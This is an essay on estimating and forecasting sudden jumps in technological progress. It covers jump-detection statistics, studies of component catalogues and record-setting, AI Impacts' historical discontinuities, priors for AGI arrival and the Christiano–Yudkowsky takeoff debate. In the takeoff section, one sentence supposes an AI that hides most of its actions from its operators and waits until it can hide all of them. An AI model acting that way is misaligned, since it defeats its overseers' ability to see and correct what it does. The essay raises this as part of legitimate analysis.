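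The same clustering makes long forecasts less certain. In this example, each jump directly triggers 0.6 further jumps on average, and those can trigger more, so the long-run intensity is 0.1/(1 − 0.6), or 0.25 a year. Over long periods, the variance in the number of jumps is about 1/(1 − 0.6)², or 6.25, times what it would be if jumps occurred independently at that rate, which makes the standard deviation about 2.5 times as large. Long stretches with no jumps alternate with bursts, and a forecaster cannot tell far in advance which will come. How often real technological advances cluster is an empirical question.

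Some jumps also have a precursor, a measurable quantity that raises their intensity before they happen. *A Deep Learning Analysis of Climate Change, Innovation, and Uncertainty* (2023) includes two examples in an economic model. The first is a sudden increase in the severity of damage from climate change, with an assumed probability of about 2% a year at 1.6 °C of warming, 8% at 1.7 °C, 18% at 1.8 °C and a third at 1.9 °C. The second is a technological breakthrough, with an assumed intensity proportional to the stock of knowledge, which research increases.

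This second assumption makes a large difference if knowledge grows quickly. For example, if the intensity of breakthroughs is 0.02 a year today and the stock of knowledge grows continuously at 10% a year, the expected number of breakthroughs over the next 20 years is 1.28, compared with 0.4 if the intensity stayed constant. The chance of at least one breakthrough rises from 33% to 72%. A forecaster who relied only on the historical frequency would miss most of this increase.

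A search model like Kortum's has a similar implication. If research keeps expanding while the best available idea stays the same, the chance of an improvement rises every year. A breakthrough can then be overdue in a way that it can't be when the jump intensity is constant. But if a field advances while its research effort stays constant, the chance of another improvement falls.

When jumps are rare, even an informative warning sign may produce many false alarms. Suppose a breakthrough has a 2% chance of occurring in a typical year, and a warning sign, such as a successful laboratory prototype, precedes 80% of breakthroughs but also appears in 10% of years without one. Seeing the sign raises the probability of a breakthrough from 2% to about 14%, and not seeing it lowers the probability to about 0.5%. About six in seven warnings will be false, but a sevenfold increase in probability may still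 justify preparing for a breakthrough. It is harder to find out how reliable a sign is, because a technology that has had only one or two breakthroughs offers few chances to test it.

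## Telling jumps from a diffusion in the historical record

The width of a forecast range depends on how often and how far a technology jumps, but it can be hard to tell whether a technology has jumped. Economists can detect jumps in share prices and exchange rates because traders quote new prices every few minutes. Most technology records contain one value a year, which hides all but the largest jumps.

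### Detecting jumps in dense data

The obvious measure of how much a price moves is its realised variance, the sum of its squared changes:

realised variance = y(1)² + y(2)² + … + y(M)²,

where the y's are the M changes in the logarithm of the price. As Barndorff-Nielsen and Shephard (2003), in *Power and bipower variation with stochastic volatility and jumps*, explain, this sum cannot separate jumps from diffusion. A turbulent diffusion can have the same realised variance as a calm one with a single jump.

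They therefore introduced a second measure, bipower variation, which multiplies each change by the next:

bipower variation = (π/2) × [|y(1)| × |y(2)| + |y(2)| × |y(3)| + … + |y(M−1)| × |y(M)|].

In a diffusion the two measures converge to the same value as the data become denser. The factor π/2 is there because the product of the absolute values of two independent normal shocks averages 2/π times their variance. A jump adds its full square to the realised variance, but in bipower variation it only multiplies its two neighbours, which are tiny if the changes cover short periods. The gap between the measures therefore estimates the contribution of jumps. *High-Frequency Jump Tests* (2017) expresses it as a share:

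jump share = (realised variance − bipower variation) / realised variance.

Suppose a price has a yearly volatility of 0.15 and jumps by 0.5 once during a year. With 250 daily changes, the realised variance is about 0.27 and the bipower variation about 0.034, so the estimated jump share is 87%. Without jumps, the estimate would be about zero, with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

Barndorff-Nielsen and Shephard (2004), in *Econometrics of testing for jumps in financial economics using bipower variation*, turned this comparison into a formal test and applied it to ten years of five-minute exchange rate data. The test rejected a continuous path on about a fifth of days. They examined eight days with large movements and clear evidence of a jump, and every jump came at the time of day when the US government releases economic statistics. On 15 January 1988, the dollar rose by about 2% against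 the German mark in five minutes, after figures showed a smaller trade deficit than the month before.

### Why yearly records hide jumps

The method fails on yearly data because the changes next to a jump are no longer tiny. With 20 yearly changes, a volatility of 0.15 and one jump of 0.5, realised variance is about 0.70 and bipower variation about 0.60. The estimated jump share is therefore 14%, with a standard error of about 17 percentage points, while the true share is 36%. The forecaster also has to estimate and subtract the drift first, because it is negligible over five minutes but can be as large as the volatility over a year.

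Barndorff-Nielsen and Shephard measured how sparse data affects jump detection in simulations with one modest jump a day. With 288 observations a day, their most reliable test detected a jump on 45% of days. With 12 observations, it detected one on 11% of days, hardly more than the 7% false-alarm rate on days without jumps.

Excess kurtosis, which is zero for normally distributed shocks, is no more useful. With 20 observations, its standard error is about √(24/20), or 1.1. If a technology with a volatility of 0.15 also has a jump of 0.3 once a decade on average, its yearly changes have an excess kurtosis of only 0.8. An excess kurtosis of that size would reach twice the standard error only with 144 years of data.

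A forecaster can also look for a single shock that is too large to be ordinary. Among 20 normal shocks, there is a 5% chance that at least one exceeds three times the volatility. If the volatility is 0.15, a shock must exceed roughly 0.45 to stand out, which would put the price at least 36% below what the drift implied. A jump of 0.3 would pass this threshold only if an ordinary shock of at least 0.15 in the same direction came in the same year, which has a probability of 16%.

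A large jump can also go undetected because it raises the volatility estimate used to detect it. In a 20-year record, a jump of 0.5 raises the estimated volatility from 0.15 to about 0.19. A threshold of three times the volatility then rises from 0.45 to about 0.56, so the jump no longer exceeds it.

The fall in solar module prices between 2011 and 2012 passes the test. The shock was nearly four times the volatility, and a record of 46 normally distributed shocks has only about a 1% chance of containing one that large. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails, but most of their records are too short to reveal a moderate jump.

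### Jumps in level and changes of slope

A sudden improvement can change either the level or the slope of a technology's path. A jump in level lowers the logarithm of cost once, and the old drift then continues from the new level. A change in slope replaces the old drift, which may be invisible at first but eventually matters more than a jump in level.

For example, suppose the logarithm of cost has an annual drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. A jump of −0.5 is obvious within a year. If the drift instead changes to −0.20, the extra fall in the first year is only 0.10, less than a one-standard-deviation shock. After five years the two changes have lowered the logarithm of cost by the same amount, and after ten years the change in drift has lowered it by twice as much as the jump.

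Slope changes take a long time to confirm. If a forecaster compares the average annual change in the k years before a known date with the average in the k years after it, the difference has a standard error of σ√(2/k), where σ is the standard deviation of annual changes. With σ = 0.15, a difference of 0.10 equals two standard errors when k is 18, so the forecaster needs 36 years of data. If the date is unknown, the forecaster needs even more, because some dates will seem to mark a change by chance.

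Confusing a single jump with a lasting acceleration leads to large errors. If a five-year record contains a level jump of −0.5, the jump adds −0.10 a year to the estimated drift. A forecaster who treats that extra drift as lasting will make the ten-year forecast too low by 1.0 on the logarithmic scale, a factor of 2.7. Mistaking an acceleration for a single jump makes the forecast too high. The two can be hard to tell apart in the solar record, where the 2012 shock shrinks from −0.49 to −0.41 when measured against the faster trend of 2008–2021, so part of the apparent jump may be a change of slope.

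### How measurement creates and hides jumps

Yearly averages can divide one jump into two smaller changes. If a price halves on 1 July, the average price falls by 25% that year and by another 33% the next. In logs, neither change passes the threshold of 0.45, although the jump itself was 0.69. Missing years can make a steady decline look like a jump. If a price falls by 20% a year and its record has a five-year gap, it appears to fall by 67% in one step. Even with dense data, the time step affects the result. For the dollar–mark exchange rate, Barndorff-Nielsen and Shephard estimated a jump share of 22% with two-hour changes but 5% with five-minute changes.

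The choice of metric also matters, even on a logarithmic scale. When a machine improves from 90% to 99% accuracy, its accuracy rises by 10%, but its error rate falls by 90%.

A third source of apparent jumps is a metric with a threshold. The range of electric aircraft may grow by 5% a year, but the number of cities they can reach from an island changes only when the range exceeds the distance to the mainland. A forecaster who cares about that crossing still does better to model the range, because its steady growth helps predict when the crossing will come.

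### Advances in electronic components

Product catalogues offer more detail than most technology records. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million records of electronic components from the distributors DigiKey and Mouser. "Punctuated equilibrium" is a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of stability separated by short bursts of change.

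They defined a capability as one numerical property of one type of component, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year, they took the 99th percentile of the products released, or the 1st percentile where lower values are better. The frontier is the best such value so far. A substantial advance is a gain of more than 0.10 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 26%. An episode is a run of consecutive years with substantial advances.

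M'Hamdi and Jeong selected 29 capabilities by hand and found that 49 of 63 episodes (77.8%) lasted a single observed year. The share stayed between 72% and 83% when they varied the threshold from 0.05 to 0.30. In 73 three-year windows that began with an advance, the first gain accounted for an average of 79.3% of the total improvement.

Random processes without long-term memory produce similar figures, so these are not strong evidence of jumps. In a larger set of 204 capabilities, 270 advances occurred in 2,449 yearly observations, a rate of 11%. If each year had an independent 11% chance of an advance, 89% of episodes would last one year, because the next year would have an 89% chance of no advance. The real share is lower, so advances were, if anything, less isolated than they would be by chance. However, the 29 selected capabilities may have advanced more often than the larger set. At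 a rate of 22%, 78% of episodes would last one year by chance.

The 79.3% figure has a similar problem. Each window is chosen to begin with an advance, so its first year is unusually good, while the next two are ordinary. Suppose the yearly percentile follows a normal random walk with a drift of 0.03 on the base-10 scale, and its yearly change exceeds 0.10 in 11% of years. The first gain would then account for roughly 70% of the three-year improvement. If the frontier instead moved only in rare independent jumps of at least 0.10, the share would be about 89%. The observed share lies between the two, so it does not show which process produced it.

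The definition of the frontier also produces some of the flat stretches. The frontier is a running maximum, so it stays level whenever a year's products are worse than earlier ones. A gain after missing years counts as one observed advance even if it took several years. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge both points and write that establishing punctuated equilibrium would require comparisons with models of smooth progress and of rare events. They tested the observed waiting times against shuffled dates of advances within each capability, and the spread differed from chance. But the evidence became weak once they allowed the rate of advance to vary slowly.

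Their forecasting test is more direct. For each of the 204 capabilities, they predicted whether the frontier would advance in a given year, using only earlier years as training data. The basic model used four facts about the frontier's history. A second model added 20 facts about the market, including the number of products, the manufacturers' shares and recent advances in other capabilities of the same type of component.

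The added data made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. Accuracy, measured as the chance that the model ranks a capability that advanced above one that did not, fell by 4.2 percentage points on average. The larger model was also overconfident. When it gave probabilities between 30% and 40%, advances followed only 10% of the time. The test found no evidence that watching neighbouring products helps a forecaster predict jumps. Other signals may still be useful, since the data contain no prices, sales or research spending.

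### Waiting times counted in attempts

For *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) collected 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine domains, including superconductors, protein structures, artificial intelligence, programming contests and Formula 1 racing. For each task, they marked the attempts that beat every earlier one. About 85% of the attempts come from Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions, but Yin and Wang found the same patterns in all nine domains.

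Waiting times between records had heavy tails, so most attempts fell within a few long periods without a record. The number of records grew faster than the logarithm of the number of attempts, which is the rate Kortum's model of independent ideas implies, but slower than linearly. Records also clustered. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one tended to take.

Yin and Wang explain all three patterns with a simple model in which a solution's performance is a weighted sum of the scores of its many components. A radical attempt draws new random scores for every component. An incremental attempt starts from the best solution so far and redraws the score of one component. Once that component improves, the search moves to the next one. A component that has had few attempts is easy to improve, so successes tend to come in bursts, and the search stalls when it reaches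 a component that is already very good.

If n attempts have taken place, Q of them since the last record, the chance that the next record takes at least w more is approximately

n/(n + w) × Q/(Q + w).

The first factor is the chance that no radical attempt succeeds, and the second is the chance that no incremental one does. If n is much larger than Q and w, the median wait is about Q attempts. The chance of a record in the next ten attempts is 50% after ten attempts without one, but only 9% after a hundred. In a Poisson process, the chance would stay the same.

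This makes records predictable only in the short run. The expected number of records grows roughly in proportion to n / ln n, so increasing the attempts from a thousand to a million multiplies it by about 500. In a Poisson process, a 500-fold increase in expected events would divide the relative standard deviation by about 22. In Yin and Wang's model it falls by only about 30%, because early bursts and stalls have lasting effects that do not average out.

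Yin and Wang's model also implies that records come faster when everyone can see the best solution. In a series of programming contests, they found about 2.3 times as many records in phases when solutions were public as in secret phases of the same length.

Yin and Wang measure time in attempts, so these results must be converted before they can inform a forecast in years. If the total number of attempts grows at a continuous rate g, then after t years n + w equals n × e^(gt), and the first factor becomes e^(−gt). This is the waiting-time distribution of an ordinary Poisson process with intensity g, which has no heavy tail. Bursts of incremental records can still occur, but a stall of millions of attempts may last only a few years if research is expanding quickly.

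The study also counts every record equally, however small. Improving the best Kaggle score in the fourth decimal place counts as much as discovering a much better superconductor. The clustering therefore concerns the timing of improvements and is not evidence of large jumps.

### Steps in the best product and trends in average cost

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found direct evidence of steps in commercial technology in 2005. The 14 technologies they studied, in four markets, had improved in irregular steps with long pauses rather than along a single S-curve. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) built a forecasting model from this finding and tested it on 25 technologies in markets such as lighting, computer memory, printers and car batteries. They recorded the best performance of any product on sale.

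The Step And Wait model predicts the size of the next improvement and the time until it comes. Each technology has its own typical step and wait, which the model estimates partly from the records of the other technologies, a form of partial pooling. It estimates that incandescent lamps improved by about 12% every 20 years, magnetic storage by 42% every 15 months, and fibre-optic transmission by a factor of nine roughly every two years.

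Sood and colleagues held back the last five years of each record and compared the forecasts with what happened:

| Model | Median error without extra data | Median error with extra data |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | – |
| Logistic curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass curve | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential trend | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The errors are differences in the logarithm of performance, and the extra data include a technology's age and its number of competitors. A forecast of no change beat every smooth curve. This is expected if steps are rare, because the best commercial incandescent lamp will probably not improve in any given five years. No change may not be a good forecast over 30 years, however. The step model's advantage depends on how error is measured. As a percentage of the actual value, its median error was 5% without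 the extra data and 7% with them, compared with 6% for the forecast of no change.

Sood and colleagues assumed that nothing improved between announced products, which biases their records somewhat toward steps. Still, the steps in some of the records are far too large to come from this assumption alone.

The cost series in Farmer and Lafond's dataset look much smoother, but most of them follow the average cost of everything produced, whereas Sood and colleagues and M'Hamdi and Jeong follow the best specification on sale. If a new product costs half as much as the old one and gains 10 percentage points of market share each year, the lowest price halves on the day of the launch, while the average price falls gradually, by 5% in the first year and 9% in the tenth.

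The best product and the typical product can be far apart. For the median capability that M'Hamdi and Jeong studied in detail, only 1.5% of product records came within 25% of the frontier. The typical product can also change while the frontier does not. In nine years when the frontier for logic cells in programmable chips did not move, chips below the frontier became substantially smaller on average.

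Standard sizes add further steps. If manufacturers sell memory chips only in capacities that double each time, the best capacity rises in jumps of 0.69 on the logarithmic scale, even if the cost of storing a bit falls a little every month. A forecast should therefore use the quantity that the decision depends on. Someone who plans to buy a million ordinary chips needs a forecast of the average cost, while someone designing a device that requires the fastest chip needs a forecast of the highest speed.

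### World output as a diffusion or a sequence of growth modes

The historical record of the world economy can support both kinds of model. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) reports that growth in world output has accelerated greatly over the past 10,000 years, but that output per person in the richest economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, treats this history as a diffusion in which growth tends to speed up as the economy becomes larger. Without the random part, a model of this type can be written as

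growth rate = s × (output)^B.

Growth is exponential if B is zero. If B is 0.5, every doubling of output raises the growth rate by 41%, so doublings come faster and faster. Output then becomes infinite after 1/(B × current growth rate) years, which is 67 years if growth is now 3% a year. Infinite output is impossible, so the model must fail before that date, perhaps after a period of extremely fast growth.

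Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, adds continuous random shocks and fits the model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE or earlier. In the fitted model, an explosion is almost inevitable, with a median date of 2047. Roodman finds that most observations lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predicted distributions. Only about a fifth should fall in that band if the model is calibrated, so the predicted ranges seem too wide. The model was also fitted to the same observations, which gives it an advantage in this test.

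In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson offered a different reading, describing two million years of world output as a sequence of three exponential growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. Output grew roughly a hundred times faster in each mode than in the one before, and increased by a factor of a few hundred before the next mode took over. The transitions are jumps in the growth rate, so output itself need not jump. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested that a new mode could appear within a century, with output doubling in days instead of years.

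It is hard to tell from the long record which reading is right, because estimates of ancient output are centuries or millennia apart, and a sudden change to a faster growth mode can look the same as a gradual acceleration. The recent record is denser and fits Hanson's description more naturally, since growth within a mode should be constant. Under Roodman's model, growth should have kept accelerating, and only a run of unfavourable shocks can explain why it didn't. But two centuries of fairly steady growth could also be a quiet period in a process that is less stable than it looks, which is how Roodman interprets them.

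In the diffusion model, the current size of the economy is evidence about when growth will accelerate, so a forecaster can update the predicted date every year. In the sequence of modes, the growth rate gives no warning before a transition begins, so the evidence about when the next one will come is mainly the timing of two earlier transitions. Even if transitions followed a Poisson process, a rate estimated from two events would have a standard error of about 70% of the estimate.

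## What other technologies reveal about the chance of a jump

A single technology's history rarely contains enough jumps to estimate how often they happen. Records of other technologies, even unrelated ones, can supply many more. These records are most useful for estimating the jump intensity and least useful for predicting when the next jump will happen.

### Estimating jump intensity from many records

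Suppose a technology has gone fifteen years without a jump. If its jump intensity is λ per year, the chance of seeing no jumps in that time is e^(−15λ), which falls below 5% once λ exceeds 0.2. The record therefore rules out intensities above about 0.2 a year but nothing lower, so the chance of a jump in the next twenty years could be anywhere from almost zero to 98%.

Now suppose the forecaster also has twenty-year records for 100 other technologies, with 20 jumps among them. If all the technologies have the same intensity and jump independently, the estimated intensity is 20 jumps in 2,000 technology-years, or 0.01 a year. The relative standard error is about 1/√20, or 22%. The estimated chance of a jump in the next twenty years is now 18%, with a 95% range of about 12% to 27%.

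The records of other technologies hardly help to predict when the jump will come. Even if the forecaster knew that the intensity was exactly 0.01, the 90% range for the wait would run from 5 to 300 years. With the 22% error, it runs from 5 to 323 years, so even unlimited further records would lower the upper end by only 23 years.

Technologies probably do not all have the same intensity. One way to allow for this is to draw each technology's intensity from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive numbers. With a mean of 0.01 and a shape parameter of 0.5, half of technologies have an intensity below 0.005, and one in ten has an intensity above 0.027. The technology's own record then changes the estimate by a version of partial pooling:

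expected intensity = (0.5 + own jumps) / (50 + own years).

The population counts for as much as 50 years of data containing half a jump. Fifteen quiet years lower the expected intensity from 0.01 to 0.0077, and the chance of a jump in the next twenty years is

1 − (65/85)^0.5 ≈ 12.5%.

A jump during those fifteen years would have raised the chance to 33%. If all technologies shared one intensity, the chance would stay at 18% whether or not a jump occurred. The two models diverge further as the period without a jump grows, and after 100 years without one the gamma model gives a chance of only 6%.

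It is hard to tell from the data which model is right, because the models make similar predictions. About two of the 100 technologies should jump more than once if they all have the same jump intensity, and about three if their intensities vary this much.

The same 20 jumps are also evidence about jump sizes. If the next jump comes from the same distribution, it has a 1 in 21 chance of being larger than all of them, though the data provide little information about how much larger it might be.

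### Jumps that affect many technologies at once

A breakthrough in a common input, such as a cheap new material, can move many technologies at once. If the 20 jumps came from five breakthroughs that each affected four technologies, the forecaster has observed only five independent events, and the relative error doubles to 45%.

Records without jumps have a similar weakness. A hundred technologies observed over the same twenty years provide 2,000 technology-years of evidence about jumps specific to one technology, but only twenty years of evidence about breakthroughs that would affect them all. If none of these breakthroughs happened in that time, their intensity could still be as high as 0.15 a year.

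Covariances from calm years do not reveal this risk. Suppose that two technologies have independent ordinary shocks with a volatility of 0.10, and that once every fifty years, on average, a common breakthrough lowers the logarithm of both costs by 1.0. With J_A and J_B for the two jumps, the yearly covariance is

covariance of ordinary shocks + common jump intensity × E[J_A × J_B] = 0 + 0.02 × 1.0 = 0.02.

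Each technology has a variance of 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, so the true correlation is 0.67. But a fifteen-year record has a 74% chance of containing no common jump, and the correlation in such a record will be zero apart from sampling error. This is the peso problem again, and it also affects portfolios. For the average progress of 50 such technologies, an estimate from years without a common jump would put volatility at 0.014, when the true figure is 0.14.

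A common breakthrough can also make other technologies informative about timing, if it reaches some of them years before the rest.

### AI Impacts' search for discontinuities

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes an attempt by the research group AI Impacts to find real jumps in 38 historical trends (Grace also gives the number as 37). The researchers measured each departure from a trend in years of progress at the past rate:

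discontinuity = (new value − previous value) / past yearly progress − years elapsed.

In an example from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a trend has been rising by two units a year and stands at 600. Five years later a new development takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For exponential trends, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values.

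The researchers called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged it to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events met both conditions:

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
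| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |
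| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |

These numbers depend on which curve the researchers extrapolated. The size of British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend.

The number of years of progress a jump represents also depends on the earlier rate of progress, not just on the jump's size. Explosives had become about four times as powerful in a thousand years, so a sudden improvement of 15% would have equaled a century of progress. For solar modules, with a drift of −0.13 a year, a century of progress would require the price to fall by a factor of about 440,000. This measure may also miss jumps that are a normal part of a trend. If a technology makes 5 units of progress about once every fifty years, its average rate is 0.1 units a year, so a jump can put it at most 50 years ahead of trend.

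AI Impacts found at least one large robust discontinuity in 12 of the 38 trends (32%), and such discontinuities accounted for 14% of all progress. The trends averaged 0.001 of these discontinuities a year, which implies a 2% chance of one in twenty years. Dividing the total number of discontinuities by the total number of years in all the trends gives a rate of only about 0.0002 a year, because a few trends include thousands of years with poor data.

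The researchers warn that these figures are at best upper bounds for technology in general, because they chose trends in which they suspected a jump. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they collected about ninety suggestions by asking people online, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs. Studying some trends for only part of their history introduced a smaller bias in the other direction.

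Even in this selected group, large discontinuities were concentrated in a minority of trends. The researchers counted 39, including those they did not consider robust. If these had fallen at random across the 38 trends, about 14 trends would have had none, but 23 did. If the rate of discontinuities varied across trends according to a gamma distribution with a shape of 0.5, about 22 would have had none. The agreement is only suggestive, because the trends differ in length and some are near duplicates. For example, Columbus's second voyage produced discontinuities in the speed of passengers, messages and weapons across the Atlantic. The 88 discontinuities of ten years or more came from 63 events.

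Trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 2.0 large discontinuities each, while the other trends averaged 0.3. The six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had none. The base rate for a new case therefore depends on which kind of trend the case resembles.

Some jumps would have been predictable from a related trend. A ballistic missile must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, whereas the fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' record managed 288. Grace points out that someone who watched rockets gain speed could have foreseen that the record would leap as soon as rockets had the range. Similarly, aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before they could fly the 1,600 miles across the Atlantic. In such cases, one closely related record is better evidence about timing than any number of unrelated ones.

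A jump may also be a sign of faster progress to come. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this association as a quick observation that needs checking. After the jump to YBa2Cu3O7, the record superconducting temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41 before. But faster progress doesn't always follow. The Great Pyramid, built within about a century of Djoser's pyramid, remained the tallest structure for nearly 4,000 years.

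### A sample not chosen for its jumps

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about jumps. After reading briefly about each one, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the discontinuities were big, including those in aviation, printing, radar and transistors. Sempere guessed that a third of these 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That would be 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8%, compared with AI Impacts' 32%.

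The yearly rate of big discontinuities depends heavily on the starting date. The average time from the first mention of a technology to its first big discontinuity was 1,055 years, or a rate of about 0.001 a year. Counting from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, and leaving out printing shortens the average to 88 years and raises the rate to about 0.01 a year.

The higher rate applies only to technologies that eventually jumped, so it leaves out all the years of the technologies that didn't. If the 38 technologies without a big discontinuity had each gone 150 years without one, there would be 11 jumps in about 6,700 technology-years, or 0.0016 a year. Sempere's overall estimate for large robust discontinuities, which allows for technologies that never jump, is about 0.001.

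An AI Impacts researcher replied that 8% might still be too high, because Wikipedia's list contains broad fields, such as robotics, as well as narrow products, such as condoms. A broad field includes many technologies, so it may well contain a jump even if jumps are rare. Sempere then divided the list into broad and narrow entries and found big discontinuities in 24% of each, but medium ones in 29% of the broad entries and only 10% of the narrow ones. With about 25 entries in each group, these results don't settle whether the objection is right.

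Another critic argued that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress is nearly useless, because almost any development looks continuous with enough hindsight and enough variables. On this view, it matters more whether a change came too abruptly for other people to respond. Sempere answered that a habit of explaining jumps away would make 12 in 50 an underestimate. The critic is still right about response, because steady progress can surprise people as much as a jump if nobody outside a small field is watching it.

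### Forecasting an event that has never happened

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used reference classes to forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work as well as people. The forecast treats AGI's arrival as a single jump. Under this assumption, all attempts at AGI so far have failed, so the estimated chance of success has to come mostly from other cases.

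Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the method, which starts from Laplace's rule of succession:

chance of success on the next trial = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2).

If every year since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI, counts as a trial, then 65 failures give a chance of 1/67, or 1.5%, for 2022. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson therefore uses a more general rule. After n failures,

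chance of success on the next trial = v / (v/f + n).

Here f is the probability of success on the first trial, and v is the number of "virtual successes", which sets how slowly failures change the estimate. If f is 1/100, a hundred failures reduce the chance to 1/200 when v is 1, but only to 1/110 when v is 10. The gamma example uses the same formula for a technology with no jumps, with a shape of 0.5 in place of v and 50 years in place of v/f.

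Davidson chose the first-trial probability by examining several reference classes: ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields have tried to develop, technologies that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. A trial can be a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. Under the last definition, a year in which computing power grows tenfold contains 231 trials, so the yearly chance of success rises with investment.

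| Definition of a trial | Low estimate of AGI by 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 25% |

Davidson's overall estimate in 2021 was 8% by 2036. The 4% estimate based on calendar years corresponds to a first-trial probability of about 1 in 300. Laplace's rule would give about 20% instead of 4%.

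Epoch AI points out that the answer depends mainly on the first-trial probability, and therefore on a subjective choice of reference classes. The basic model also gives every trial the same chance of success and leaves out evidence about how close AI is to the goal. Davidson acknowledged that this omission made the near-term probabilities too high, because AI systems were then far less capable than AGI. The same omission will make the probabilities too low when AI systems come close to AGI.

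Still, the method shows that a run of failures is only weak evidence of impossibility if early success was always unlikely. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave a 20% probability to AGI being impossible. If the first-trial probability, assuming AGI is possible, is 1 in 300, then 64 years of failure raise the 20% only to 23%. Under Laplace's rule they raise it to 94%, because that rule makes early success very likely if AGI is possible.

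### Whether weaker versions come first

Base rates of this kind are central to a long argument about AI. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that AI would have a huge economic effect before it became extremely powerful. Specifically, he expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that the essay revived some of Robin Hanson's earlier arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could become powerful very suddenly, criticised the essay line by line in a 2021 exchange with Christiano.

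Christiano starts from the premise that a slightly worse AI will probably come before an extremely intelligent one. Yudkowsky agrees that some precursor nearly always exists but thinks it may not matter. The first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it became critical, but this gave the world no useful warning.

History mostly supports the premise. Korzekwa (2022) found in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that the first version of a major technology almost always had little practical value. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph took most of a day to send a short message and failed within weeks, and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic ended in a crash landing. The telegraph and the flight are both among AI Impacts' ten events, so a jump equal to hundreds of years of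 progress at the earlier rate on one measure can have little immediate effect.

Korzekwa's clearest exception is the first nuclear weapon. Its designers worked in secret, in a hurry and with very scarce materials, so they solved the practical problems before they tested anything. A similar project to build AI could skip the weak version too. Korzekwa also found that progress often speeds up after the first version appears. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, but every six months for more than 15 years after the invention of the laser. A poor first version may therefore give only a short warning. These are informal observations, and Korzekwa estimated a 50% chance that at least one of the patterns described was mostly wrong.

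The next premise is that a slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect as the better one. Yudkowsky considers this the weakest step. Chimpanzees have most of the biology behind human intelligence but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. Some thresholds also lie outside the technology. An AI that designs vaccines faster changes little if approval and production cause most of the delay, and an AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators might do nothing until it could hide them all.

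Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. Qualities that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly, but developers work directly on making AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more steadily. AI Impacts' data are consistent with this, since large discontinuities were common in product features and absent from measures of a product's main purpose, although six trends is a small sample. Yudkowsky answers that, whatever evolution selected for, a fairly small change to an ape's brain produced abilities that extended to nuclear physics. This shows that such a change is possible, but not that AI developers will find one before they have built many useful systems without it.

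Christiano also argues that valuable fields attract many researchers, who quickly find the easy improvements, so further progress takes a lot of work. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, the researcher Carl Shulman adds that past ideas have been small and numerous enough for the law of large numbers to work fairly well. For example, if a field makes a thousand independent advances a year, and the logarithms of their sizes have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.1, then a year's progress has a standard deviation of only about 5% of its expected value. Shulman expects AI progress to accelerate enormously once AI helps to improve AI, but he thinks a huge algorithmic leap at the same moment would be an unlikely coincidence.

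### Whether the base rate applies to AI

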